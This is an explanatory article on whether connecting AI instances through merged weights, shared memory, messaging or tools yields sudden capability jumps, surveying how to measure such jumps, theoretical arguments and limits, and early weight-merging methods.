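# Capability jumps from connecting previously isolated AI instances and memories

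## What it means to connect AI instances, and what counts as a jump

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually run as many separate copies at once. Each copy works on its own conversation or task and doesn't share what it finds out with the others. Developers can connect these systems by merging two models into one, giving the copies a shared notebook, letting them write to each other, or attaching them to outside software such as a search engine. Any of these links can make a system more capable without anyone training a larger model. It is an open question whether the gain comes gradually or in one step. If it can come in one step, a safety test on a single copy might miss what the same model can do a week later as part of a group.

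### Why copies share nothing by default

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and ordinary use doesn't change. An instance is one running copy of the model. All instances of a model have identical weights, so they start with the same knowledge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this knowledge "parametric memory" in its tutorial *Parametric memory and context*. The only other information an instance has is its context, which is the text and other input it can use while it produces a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to a working memory, as opposed to the mass of data the model was trained on.

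Two instances of one model therefore differ only in their contexts and in the randomness of text generation, and by default nothing carries text from one context to another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its programming interface as stateless, so the programmer's software has to send the whole conversation again with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same default for OpenAI's models. The documentation of Kimi, a Chinese model family, gives an example in which a user mentions being 27 in one request and the model does not have that information in the next. Anthropic now offers, in beta, a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers, but the conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and the feature only saves the software from resending old messages.

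Suppose one instance spends six hours finding out that a software library crashes on dates before 1970. The model's weights do not change, so the discovery exists only in that instance's context, and another instance given the same bug the next morning has to start from scratch. A memory store removes this barrier. It is a record outside the model, such as a file or database, that instances write to and later read from. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, copies the relevant entries into the new instance's context.

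### Four types of connection

A connection is any link that lets one AI instance or model use another's knowledge or abilities, or an outside tool. Types of connection differ in what passes along the link.

The deepest way to connect AI instances is through their weights. Someone with two versions of an open model, one tuned on French and one on medical questions, can average the two sets of weights number by number, hoping to get a model that answers medical questions in French. No text passes between instances. If the merge works, every instance of the new model starts with both skills.

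Shared memory passes written records between instances, often ones that never run at the same time. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, gives an example from its Copilot assistants. One agent (an instance that acts through tools) reviews a proposed change to a program, notices the naming rule for the project's log files and stores it. Later, a second agent building a new component finds the entry, verifies it and follows the rule. A third uses the entry to find the right log while helping a developer fix a fault. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* adds that a business customer's administrators can view and delete such entries, so people can inspect this kind of link in a way they can't with an average of weights.

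Running instances can be connected by letting them send each other messages. In an office scenario from *Worse Together* (2026), four colleagues have computing jobs queued overnight on a shared cluster, and the jobs need almost three times the available budget. One colleague's agent can look up the other three colleagues' agents and message them about who runs what. An agent can also hand over a whole task by message. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a workspace for teams of Claude agents with a handoff command that packages the progress so far, the files touched, the decisions made, the open questions and the reason for the task.

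Tools connect an instance to outside software. A chatbot multiplies two ten-digit numbers more reliably with a calculator, and it has to look up this morning's weather to report it. Tools belong with the other three because here too, adding a link lets the system do more while its weights stay the same.

Real systems combine these types of connection. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a log that any of them could read or add to at any time, so it served as both a message channel and a memory store. An experiment that switches on such a system can measure the total gain but can't show which type of connection produced it.

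When people call a capability gain from connecting AI instances a "jump", they may mean that it is large compared with earlier progress, that it appears abruptly as the connection gets stronger, or that the same instances working separately could not have matched it. A gain can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

### Size: how far ahead of the trend

AI Impacts, a research project that collected historical jumps in technology to judge whether AI might produce one, measures size in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares a new value with the one that the earlier trend would have led people to expect:

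size of jump in years = (new value − expected value) ÷ earlier yearly rate

In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, so its expected value now is 610. A new development reaches 800, which is 190 units more than expected, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years of progress as a substantial discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years as a large one. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to establish that the new point departs from it. If a field stalls for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the measure gives zero, because the field has only caught up with its earlier trend. A connection between AI instances would also score zero if it merely brought a stalled benchmark back to its old trend.

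Whether a change counts as a jump depends heavily on which curve is used as the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of Royal Navy ships if the expected growth is linear or exponential. It finds none more than ten years ahead of the trend if the expected growth is hyperbolic, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a similar point about world economic output, where the industrial revolution looks like an explosion when plotted over millennia but fits a single hyperbolic curve.

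AI Impacts' ten-year threshold can be impossible to reach on an AI benchmark with a maximum score. Suppose the best systems scored 40 out of 100 on a test half a year ago and had been gaining 20 points a year. The trend predicts a score of 50 now, so a newly connected team that scores 80 is 30 points, or a year and a half, ahead. That is a striking result, but no score on this test could be ten years ahead, because at 20 points a year the whole scale covers only five years of progress. For AI, the number of months or years gained is therefore more useful than the thresholds. A new benchmark has no trend to compare against, which is why AI Impacts leaves out points with fewer than two predecessors.

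### Shape: what happens between no connection and full connection

A before-and-after comparison will always look abrupt because the connection is switched on all at once. The shape test adds measurements at intermediate levels of connection. Experimenters can vary how much of one model's weights they mix into another, how many stored entries an instance may read, how often agents exchange messages, or how many agents form a team.

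A lone agent might score 20 and a team of 16 might score 80. If teams of two, four and eight score 35, 50 and 65, each doubling adds 15 points and there is no jump. If they score 21, 22 and 24, most of the gain comes between eight and 16, and the next step is to test teams of ten, 12 and 14. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a good template in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They held the budget at 100 agents and divided it in different ways, from 100 agents working alone, through ten teams of ten, to a single team of 100. Because the budget was fixed, a jump between two neighboring team sizes could not come from extra agents.

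Capability can change suddenly in deployment even if it rises along a smooth curve in the laboratory. An operator who turns on shared memory for every instance in one software update skips the intermediate settings, so users see the whole gain overnight. If the curve is smooth, though, small trials beforehand would have shown where it was heading.

### Reach: whether separate instances could get there

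Instances without any connection can still attempt the same task side by side. If a verifier is available, a test that shows whether a result is right or better than the last one, someone can keep the best attempt and discard the rest. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

best@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

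If a single attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 40 percent of the time, and at least one of fifty will succeed 92 percent of the time. A connected team of fifty instances that solved the task 90 percent of the time would therefore do no better than fifty isolated instances. For tasks with graded scores, best@k is the expected top score among k runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9: one run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9.

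The formula is easy to misuse because p differs from problem to problem. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies it to each problem separately and then averages the results. Averaging p first gives too high an answer, as *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out. For example, if p is 20 percent for one problem and zero for another, the average p is 10 percent, and the formula gives a success rate of 65 percent at ten attempts. The true figure is 45 percent, because the model never solves the second problem however many attempts it makes.

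Hard problems also slow the gains from repeated attempts. On a single problem, each further attempt cuts the failure rate by a constant factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that improvement over a whole benchmark follows a much slower power law when enough of its problems have success rates close to zero. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, halving it takes four times as many attempts. Attempts that tend to fail together are even less likely to produce a success than the formula for independent attempts predicts, according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). Ignoring these effects overestimates what isolated instances can do, which can hide a real jump from connecting them.

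It is safer to measure. Park and colleagues run n solo trials, count the s successes and calculate the chance that a random draw of k trials includes at least one of them:

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six successes in 64 trials give a best@3 of 25.9 percent. With no successes in 64 the estimate is zero for any k, but the true p could still be as high as 4.6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and five instances with that p would succeed about one time in five. A record of pure failure by single instances is weaker evidence than it looks.

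Comparing connected instances with best@k can mislead even when best@k is estimated perfectly, because connected instances do more work. Park and colleagues write team@k for the result of k agents that can communicate. By the end of their main experiment, the teams had produced nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as the same number of separate agents. Some of this extra work was coordination, meaning the time and tokens used for communicating, waiting and resolving conflicts. A team@k above best@k might therefore reflect only the extra computing. To rule this out, team@k can be compared with a matched-compute baseline, an unconnected system with the same total budget.

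The correction can be large. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works it out for a debate in which K agents answer over T rounds and, from the second round on, each reads the others' latest messages. The debate costs as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of a single run's tokens that belongs to the answer rather than the prompt. Five agents, two rounds and an r of one half make 20, so the fair opponent for five debaters is 20 separate answers. Comparison with a single run can reverse the verdict. In debate experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, one run averaged 67.0 percent and the debate 71.5 percent, an apparent gain, yet a plain majority vote over five separate answers reached 74.7 percent with less computing.

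The team and the baseline can rarely have exactly equal budgets, because a budget has several parts: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of samples, and tool calls. For example, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) equalizes only reasoning tokens. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for such cases, a baseline that uses no more than the team and does at least as well rules out a benefit from communication, but evidence for a benefit requires the team to beat a baseline that uses at least as much. Even then, the team has beaten only that baseline, and there may be a better way to use separate instances.

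Some connections also provide things that extra compute cannot. An instance without a search engine will not find this morning's weather, however long it thinks. Tools and shared memory can pass the reach test just by supplying information that the isolated instances never had.

### How a score can create a jump

Each of these tests relies on a score, and some scores make smooth progress look sudden. Researchers debated this problem for larger models well before they considered connected ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness came mainly from the researchers' choice of metric.

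Their argument starts from tasks that give credit only for a perfect answer. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the probability that the whole answer is right is roughly p^L. The table shows this probability for ten tokens, assuming the errors are independent.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
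|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The last column falls steadily while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, where improvement looked sudden under exact-match scoring but gradual when they counted wrong digits. They also attributed the apparent jumps to small tests. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will most likely score zero on a hundred questions, and when they added questions, every model in the family did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

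The replies have narrowed this conclusion without overturning it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a continuous score can improve while the model learns nothing about the task. One example is the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. On four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always gives the first option 100 percent averages 1.5. A model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75, half the error, though it is no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation, where the break persists under the gentler metrics too.

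The results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) fit neither camp. The researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, even on a continuous measure of error. The share of successes rose gradually as the models grew, so a researcher who trained one model per size could see a leap when only the odds of success had improved. The two clusters did appear abruptly, at a minimum size. Anyone running the shape test on connected agents could make the same mistake, and needs many runs at each setting before drawing conclusions from a leap between two settings.

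By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and inside models during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends checking any claimed jump by using a continuous score, trying different prompts, and separating easy tasks from hard ones, because averaging over both can itself produce a threshold.

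A jump that comes from an all-or-nothing score can still matter. Suppose shared notes raise an agent's reliability from 90 to 99 percent per step. Its completion rate on a ten-step task then rises from 35 to 90 percent. If the task is breaking into a computer network, that increase matters because nine correct steps out of ten may be worth nothing to the attacker. But an evaluator who had tracked reliability per step and knew the number of steps could have calculated the jump beforehand.

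## What theory predicts about thresholds and limits

Predicting the size of such a jump requires a theory of how connections increase capability. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least 2008 that AI systems able to share with each other could become far more capable than those that can't, and a simple probability model shows how that might happen. But results from computer engineering, statistics and information theory place upper limits on these gains.

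### Arguments for a jump

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "collective superintelligence": a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many very general fields. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, notes that such a system is especially good at tasks its members can split up and complete in parallel. Bostrom compares it with present-day organizations because humanity's collective intelligence has already grown by large factors since prehistory. That growth took thousands of years, as populations grew and communication improved.

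AI could advance faster if there is an overhang, meaning capability that existing models could show but don't because some easy addition is missing. Bostrom gives the example of hardware. If the software for human-level AI arrives late, there may already be enough computers to run a great many copies of it at once. The same reasoning applies to connections between instances. If a million instances already run every day and lack only a shared memory, adding one would release all the capability that its absence had held back. This produces a jump only if the connection is easy to add, arrives late and makes a large difference. Bostrom wrote before today's language models existed, so his argument can't establish whether they meet these conditions.

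In blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention led to the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. Hanson's post "Shared AI Wins", reprinted in the book of the debate by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala, observes that AI systems have enormous difficulty communicating with each other. Reducing that difficulty is therefore valuable, and groups of AIs that can share data are more likely to make new developments than AIs that can't. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of different designs would struggle to use each other's parts, so improvements would accumulate within a single project.

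Both positions depend on how hard it is for AI systems to share abilities. Capability spreads gradually if sharing gets easier over many years, as developers agree on standards, but if it gets easier all at once, every system on the network gains the others' abilities at the same time. Language models have removed part of the difficulty that existed in 2008, since even models from rival companies can read each other's text.

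*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this line of thought to language-model agents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. The paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first arrive in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Most safety research is based on the assumption that AGI will arrive as a single system.

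Their example is a financial report. Agent A runs the project and asks agent B, which has a search engine, for market news and company filings. Agent C specializes in reading documents and extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyze trends in those figures, and A writes up the result. Together they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. The example is modest because a developer could also give one agent all three abilities. The argument is stronger when there are thousands of specialists, because no single agent could hold all their tools and instructions at once, or when a cheap specialist does a job for which a general model would be too expensive.

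Such a network depends on a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, two published standards that let agents find and use tools and each other's services. They suspect that the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents. While adding an agent to a company's systems is costly, the network stays sparse. If standards bring that cost close to zero, the network could rapidly grow denser, outpacing the safeguards the paper proposes.

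They leave open whether the transition would be gradual or sudden. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and chooses an agent for each part, could improve the whole network at once. Adding a new orchestrator to existing agents takes few resources, so this second route is an overhang in Bostrom's sense. There might also be no clear moment of arrival. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems beyond any of its members, over a wide enough range of fields. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many agents or links this would take, so it can't be used to predict where a threshold lies or whether there is one.

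### How pooling partial results changes the odds

Suppose a server keeps crashing, and explaining the fault takes five separate findings. Each agent that investigates makes each finding with probability 0.3, independently of the other findings and the other agents. A lone agent makes all five with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent. With ten isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all five is still only 2.4 percent.

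Now suppose the agents pool their findings, so that whatever one agent discovers, all of them have. A pool of m agents misses a particular finding only if every member misses it, which happens with probability 0.7^m. Therefore

chance of all five = (1 − 0.7^m)^5

If ten agents pool their findings, they have an 87 percent chance of holding all five. Without pooling, it would take about 830 agents to have the same chance that one of them holds all five. Ten isolated agents make just as many discoveries as ten connected ones and are just as likely to have all five findings between them. This is a small example of an overhang, because the findings sit in separate contexts where no agent can combine them.

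| Agents in the pool | Average number of findings | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2.55 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 3.29 | 12% |
| 5 | 4.16 | 40% |
| 10 | 4.86 | 87% |

The gain easily passes the reach test, because ten isolated agents fall far short of it. The rise is steep but smooth, and the largest step, from adding the fifth agent, is only 14.5 percentage points. The rise also looks smooth if the number of agents stays at ten and only the grouping changes. Ten separate agents succeed 2.4 percent of the time, five separate pairs 16 percent, two teams of five 64 percent and a single team of ten 87 percent. Part of the steepness comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for four findings out of five. The average number of findings grows fastest at the beginning and then levels off.

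The rise in success looks more like a jump for larger tasks. If the explanation takes 1,000 findings instead of five, and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance of success rises from 10 to 90 percent between about 17 and 26 agents. For five findings, the same rise occurs between about three and 11. It takes roughly eight or nine extra agents in either case, but starts later for the larger task. An experimenter who tested the larger task by doubling the team would see a success rate of practically zero with eight agents, 4 percent with 16 and 99 percent with 32. Testing 20 and 24 agents as well would show that the success rate rises gradually.

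The model's assumptions favor the connected team in several ways. It assumes that every finding reaches the pool intact. If half the findings are never recorded or are recorded in an unusable form, and the team has to work from the shared record, ten agents succeed 33 percent of the time instead of 87. The model also leaves out false findings. If each agent has a 10 percent chance of adding one, a pool of ten agents' findings contains at least one falsehood 65 percent of the time, so the need for a verifier grows with the pool. Finally, the model assumes that someone will recognize that the five findings belong together.

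*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how far real teams fall short of perfect pooling. The researchers built decision problems from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient for the right decision. For example, one fact in a payroll tax problem is that a worker named George received $5,012. They compared one model that had all the facts with a team in which each participant had one fact. Across eight models and 12 collections of source material, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower. It fell another 19.9 points when the participants had to find their facts in the source documents. No participant in those document-reading teams had enough material to decide correctly alone, so connecting them still helped a great deal, but much less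 than perfect pooling would have.

### When scattered links form one large network

In the server example, every agent sees everything. In a large network, each agent may have only a few contacts, and a finding has to travel through intermediaries to reach the rest. The number of agents that can pool their findings then depends on how the agents are linked.

The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked this out in 1960 for networks whose links fall at random. Let c be the average number of links per agent and S the share of all agents that belong to the largest connected group, in a very large network. An agent is outside that group only if none of its links lead into it. The number of its links into the group averages cS, and for random links the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share outside the group, 1 − S, must equal this chance, which gives

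S = 1 − e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, meaning that every group is a negligible part of the whole. Once c passes 1, a second solution appears and a large group forms. It contains 18 percent of the agents when they average 1.1 links each, 58 percent at 1.5 and 80 percent at 2. In a network of a million agents, raising the average from 0.5 links to 1.5 increases the largest group from a few dozen agents to about 583,000.

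This is a real threshold, which the pooling model lacks. It is not a leap in the strict sense, because S climbs from zero starting at c = 1. Just past the threshold, each extra hundredth of a link per agent adds roughly two percentage points to S. But an operator who adds links steadily and watches only the size of the largest group would see almost no change for a long time, then very fast growth.

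The result applies to AI agents only if links form more or less at random and agents pass on what they receive. Many systems instead have an orchestrator or a shared memory store that every agent uses, so a single link per agent connects everyone and there is no threshold to cross. If each link works only with probability t, the large group appears when c × t passes 1, so links that work half the time have to be twice as numerous. Even working links lose detail over long distances. Two members of a million-agent network with an average of two links per agent are typically about 20 steps apart, and if each step preserves 90 percent of the findings, only about 12 percent of one agent's findings reach the other.

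Finally, the task must require a very large group. Ten agents are usually enough for the server investigation. A random network of a million agents contains hundreds of separate groups of exactly ten even at half a link per agent, so some of those groups would solve the problem well before the network reached its threshold. Crossing the threshold would bring a jump only on tasks that need findings from thousands of agents at once, and it isn't clear which tasks those are.

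A different kind of threshold, measured in groups of language models, depends on the number of agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and score points if their choices match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To study large populations, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. In small groups, chance decided which word everyone adopted. Above a critical size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word.

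The critical size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. The group's choice could even be the opposite of the individual's. Single instances of Meta's Llama models preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended toward "gay". However, Flint and colleagues measured conventions and biases in a game with no right answer, so their results are not evidence that there is a critical size for solving a problem.

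### Work that agents cannot divide

The arguments so far treat each new agent as a pure gain. Engineers who joined computers into larger systems learned decades ago that it isn't one. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply their results to AI agents, starting with Amdahl's law. Let u be the share of a job that has to happen in sequence, so that agents can't divide it. If n agents split the rest evenly and lose no time on coordination, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

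speedup = 1 ÷ (u + (1 − u)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, if 5 percent of the work can't be divided among agents, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 20 times as fast. If half the work can't be divided, the limit is twice as fast. The law predicts no threshold, because the second agent brings the largest gain and each later one brings less.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with 20 subtasks each. The jobs ranged from highly divisible, with 18 independent subtasks, to mostly sequential, with 16 subtasks that depended on one another. As Amdahl's law predicts, the speedups were large on divisible jobs and almost zero on sequential ones, though most teams fell short of the theoretical limit. In these runs, the researchers had assigned the subtasks in advance. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves,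 the median speedup dropped from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent.

The self-organized agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started on subtasks whose prerequisites didn't exist yet. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with four for the teams with assigned work. Their one advantage was that when an agent was slow, the others could take over its subtasks. Coordination also takes more work as the number of possible conversations grows. Five agents form ten pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. Routing everything through a coordinator reduces this to one channel per agent, but then the whole team depends on the coordinator.

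An extension of Amdahl's law by the computer scientist Neil Gunther includes the cost of keeping every pair of workers consistent. If q is that cost, then

speedup = n ÷ (1 + u(n − 1) + q × n(n − 1))

With u at 5 percent and q at 0.1 percent, the speedup peaks at about nine with 31 agents and falls to 6.3 with 100. On this account, adding agents to a team past its best size slows it down, and an operator who has measured only one team size can't tell which side of the peak the team is on.

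These laws describe how long a fixed job takes. They limit capability only when time matters, as it does for a defender who has to find a flaw before an attacker does, or for a task that would take one agent a year. A team can also use its extra members to attempt a bigger job in the same time. If the added work divides well, the indivisible share of the job shrinks and the ceiling on speedup rises. Amdahl's law also doesn't cover whether a team can solve a problem that an isolated agent would never solve. In the server investigation, for example, pooling helped because it brought partial results together, not because it made the work faster.

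### Agents that make the same mistakes

The server example assumed that the agents' failures were independent. That assumption fits copies of one model poorly, because copies tend to overlook the same things. But Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that digital agents can be copies of a single model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n agents' results have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they are always the same, the agents are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

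effective team size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A team of agents with correlation ρ is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent agents. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten agents to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent agent. Amdahl's law is the same formula, with the indivisible share of the work in place of the correlation. If 5 percent of the work is indivisible, a team can never be more than 20 times as fast as one agent, just as a correlation of 0.05 limits a team to the equivalent of 20 independent agents.

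Correlation also makes pooling much less effective. Suppose that each of the five findings in the server example has a 30 percent chance of being one that the agents either all make or all miss, and that the agents otherwise search independently. The average agent is as good as before, but the pool of ten now succeeds 27 percent of the time instead of 87.

Is ρ a constant, or does it change as the team grows? Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made this question the center of a scaling law. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together exert less force per person than they do alone. Their assumption is that correlation follows a power law, ρ = a × n^(−β), which turns the formula for effective team size into

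effective team size = n ÷ (1 + a(n − 1) × n^(−β))

How effective size grows then depends on β. If β is zero, correlation stays constant however large the team is, and effective size can't exceed 1/a. If β is between zero and one, effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is one or more, effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

They estimated a and β on question-answering tests with teams of up to 30 agents. When copies of a small Qwen model (an open model family from Alibaba) debated their answers, β was close to zero on all three tests. The ceilings were about 1.2 effective agents on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on a set of arithmetic word problems. When agents reconsidered their own answers to the word problems without debating, β was about 0.25, and 30 agents were equivalent to nearly six effective agents. Extending that curve far beyond the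 tested range would make a thousand agents equivalent to about 16. Teams that mixed three model families had higher but still low ceilings, such as 1.9 instead of 1.2 on one of the multiple-choice tests.

Debate lowers the effective size because, in Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each contact with an agent that holds the majority answer gives a dissenter a small chance of adopting it. Agreement then depends on the number of contacts, so hearing four peers once has about the same effect as hearing one peer four times. On the word problems, different ways of arranging 12 contacts in teams of ten led to nearly equal levels of agreement, between 0.66 and 0.69. A control experiment suggests that the content of the messages mattered little. Agents that received answers to unrelated questions ended up with about as much variety as agents that only reread their own work.

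Effective size measures the variety of answers, so a team that unanimously finds the right answer has as low an effective size as one that unanimously agrees on a wrong answer. On the word problems, debate and self-correction both raised accuracy from about 10 percent to between 26 and 28 percent, despite very different effective sizes. Bertalanič and Fortuna's second measure, based on whether answers are right or wrong, shows a hard ceiling for both methods on this test. With either measure, the law describes agents answering a question they have all read. It does not cover agents that explore different parts of a problem and come back with different results.

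Whether agreement helps depends on which way agents change their minds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a threshold for this. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent becomes right with probability x, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability y. Discussion then lowers average accuracy whenever the agents start above

x ÷ (x + y)

Suppose that in one round of discussion, agents with wrong answers switch to right ones 30 percent of the time, and agents with right answers switch to wrong ones 10 percent of the time. Discussion then raises accuracy only if it starts below 75 percent. Agents that start at 60 percent accuracy rise to 66 percent after one round, while agents that start at 90 percent fall to 84 percent. As models get better at a task, they can therefore pass the threshold above which discussion lowers their accuracy, unless they also become less likely to talk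 each other out of right answers.

### What a message can add

The most general objection to jumps comes from information theory. Tran and Kiela start from the data processing inequality, which holds that processing data can't increase what the data reveal about something else. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C the full context and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Writing I(Y; C) for the mutual information between Y and C, which measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y, the inequality is

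I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal agent that has the whole context never does worse than a team that passes around summaries of it. The single agent could write the same messages to itself, read them, and reach any conclusion a second agent could draw from them.

The inequality depends heavily on the assumption that the model is ideal, and real models overlook material in long documents. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, and the inequality then no longer determines which system is better. A single model given a 500-page file may miss the crucial line on page 300, while an agent assigned only the 20 pages that include it would find it. They therefore expect single agents to lead when the context is clean, and teams to catch up as the context gets longer or noisier.

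The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to use information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so a message that gives them as 89 and 97 adds no information in the technical sense. It still saves the reader a search, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, the reader may never be able to finish that search. Similarly, an agent that spends a day finding a proof and sends it to another agent saves the second agent that work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this point about a related result, which is that messages carry no new information when all the agents start with the same evidence. A model with limited computing can still improve by thinking longer, and discussion is one way to do that. Experiments would have to show whether discussion works better than other uses of the same computing.

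The objection is much weaker when agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd or even. One or two agents can only guess, because the answer still depends on the coins they haven't seen. Their chance of being right stays at 50 percent until all three share their results, when it rises to 100 percent. With a hundred coins, it would stay at 50 percent until the hundredth agent joined. This model has the sharpest jump of any here, and the jump appears however the answers are scored, because the results reveal nothing about the answer until all of them are combined. A secret key works the same way if it is split so that no incomplete set of pieces gives any information about it. Most investigations don't, because four clues out of five usually narrow down the answer.

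Agents can also gather new evidence, whereas both information arguments assume that all the evidence exists before the conversation begins. If ten agents run tests, query databases or open web pages in different places, each has something to tell the others. The inequality still holds for everything they have collected, so one agent that had made all the same observations and could use them perfectly would be at no disadvantage. In the server example, a single agent that investigates ten times and keeps its notes has the same 87 percent chance of finding all five causes as the pool of ten, though it may need ten times as long. If it starts each investigation with an empty context, the chance that at least one of the ten investigations finds all five is 2.4 percent.

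## Experiments on merging model weights

Agents that exchange messages can pass on only what they can write down. Merging works on the weights directly, so it could in principle combine skills that neither model can describe. A merged model can also be compared with a single model trained on both models' data from the start, a natural baseline that most other ways of connecting instances lack.

### How merging works

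Merging usually begins with copies of one base model. To merge a French model with a medical one, developers first train each copy further on its own subject, a step called fine-tuning. They subtract the base's weights from each copy's weights, which leaves two lists of changes, and add a weighted sum of the changes back to the base:

merged model = base + v × French change + w × medical change

The factors v and w set the strength of each change. If both are one half, the result is the plain average of the two fine-tuned models.

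The two changes can push the same weight in opposite directions. The table shows how a plain average and TIES, a more careful method, would each change four made-up weights.

| Weight | Base | French change | Medical change | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| 3 | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.50 |
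| 4 | 0.10 | +0.30 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.30 |

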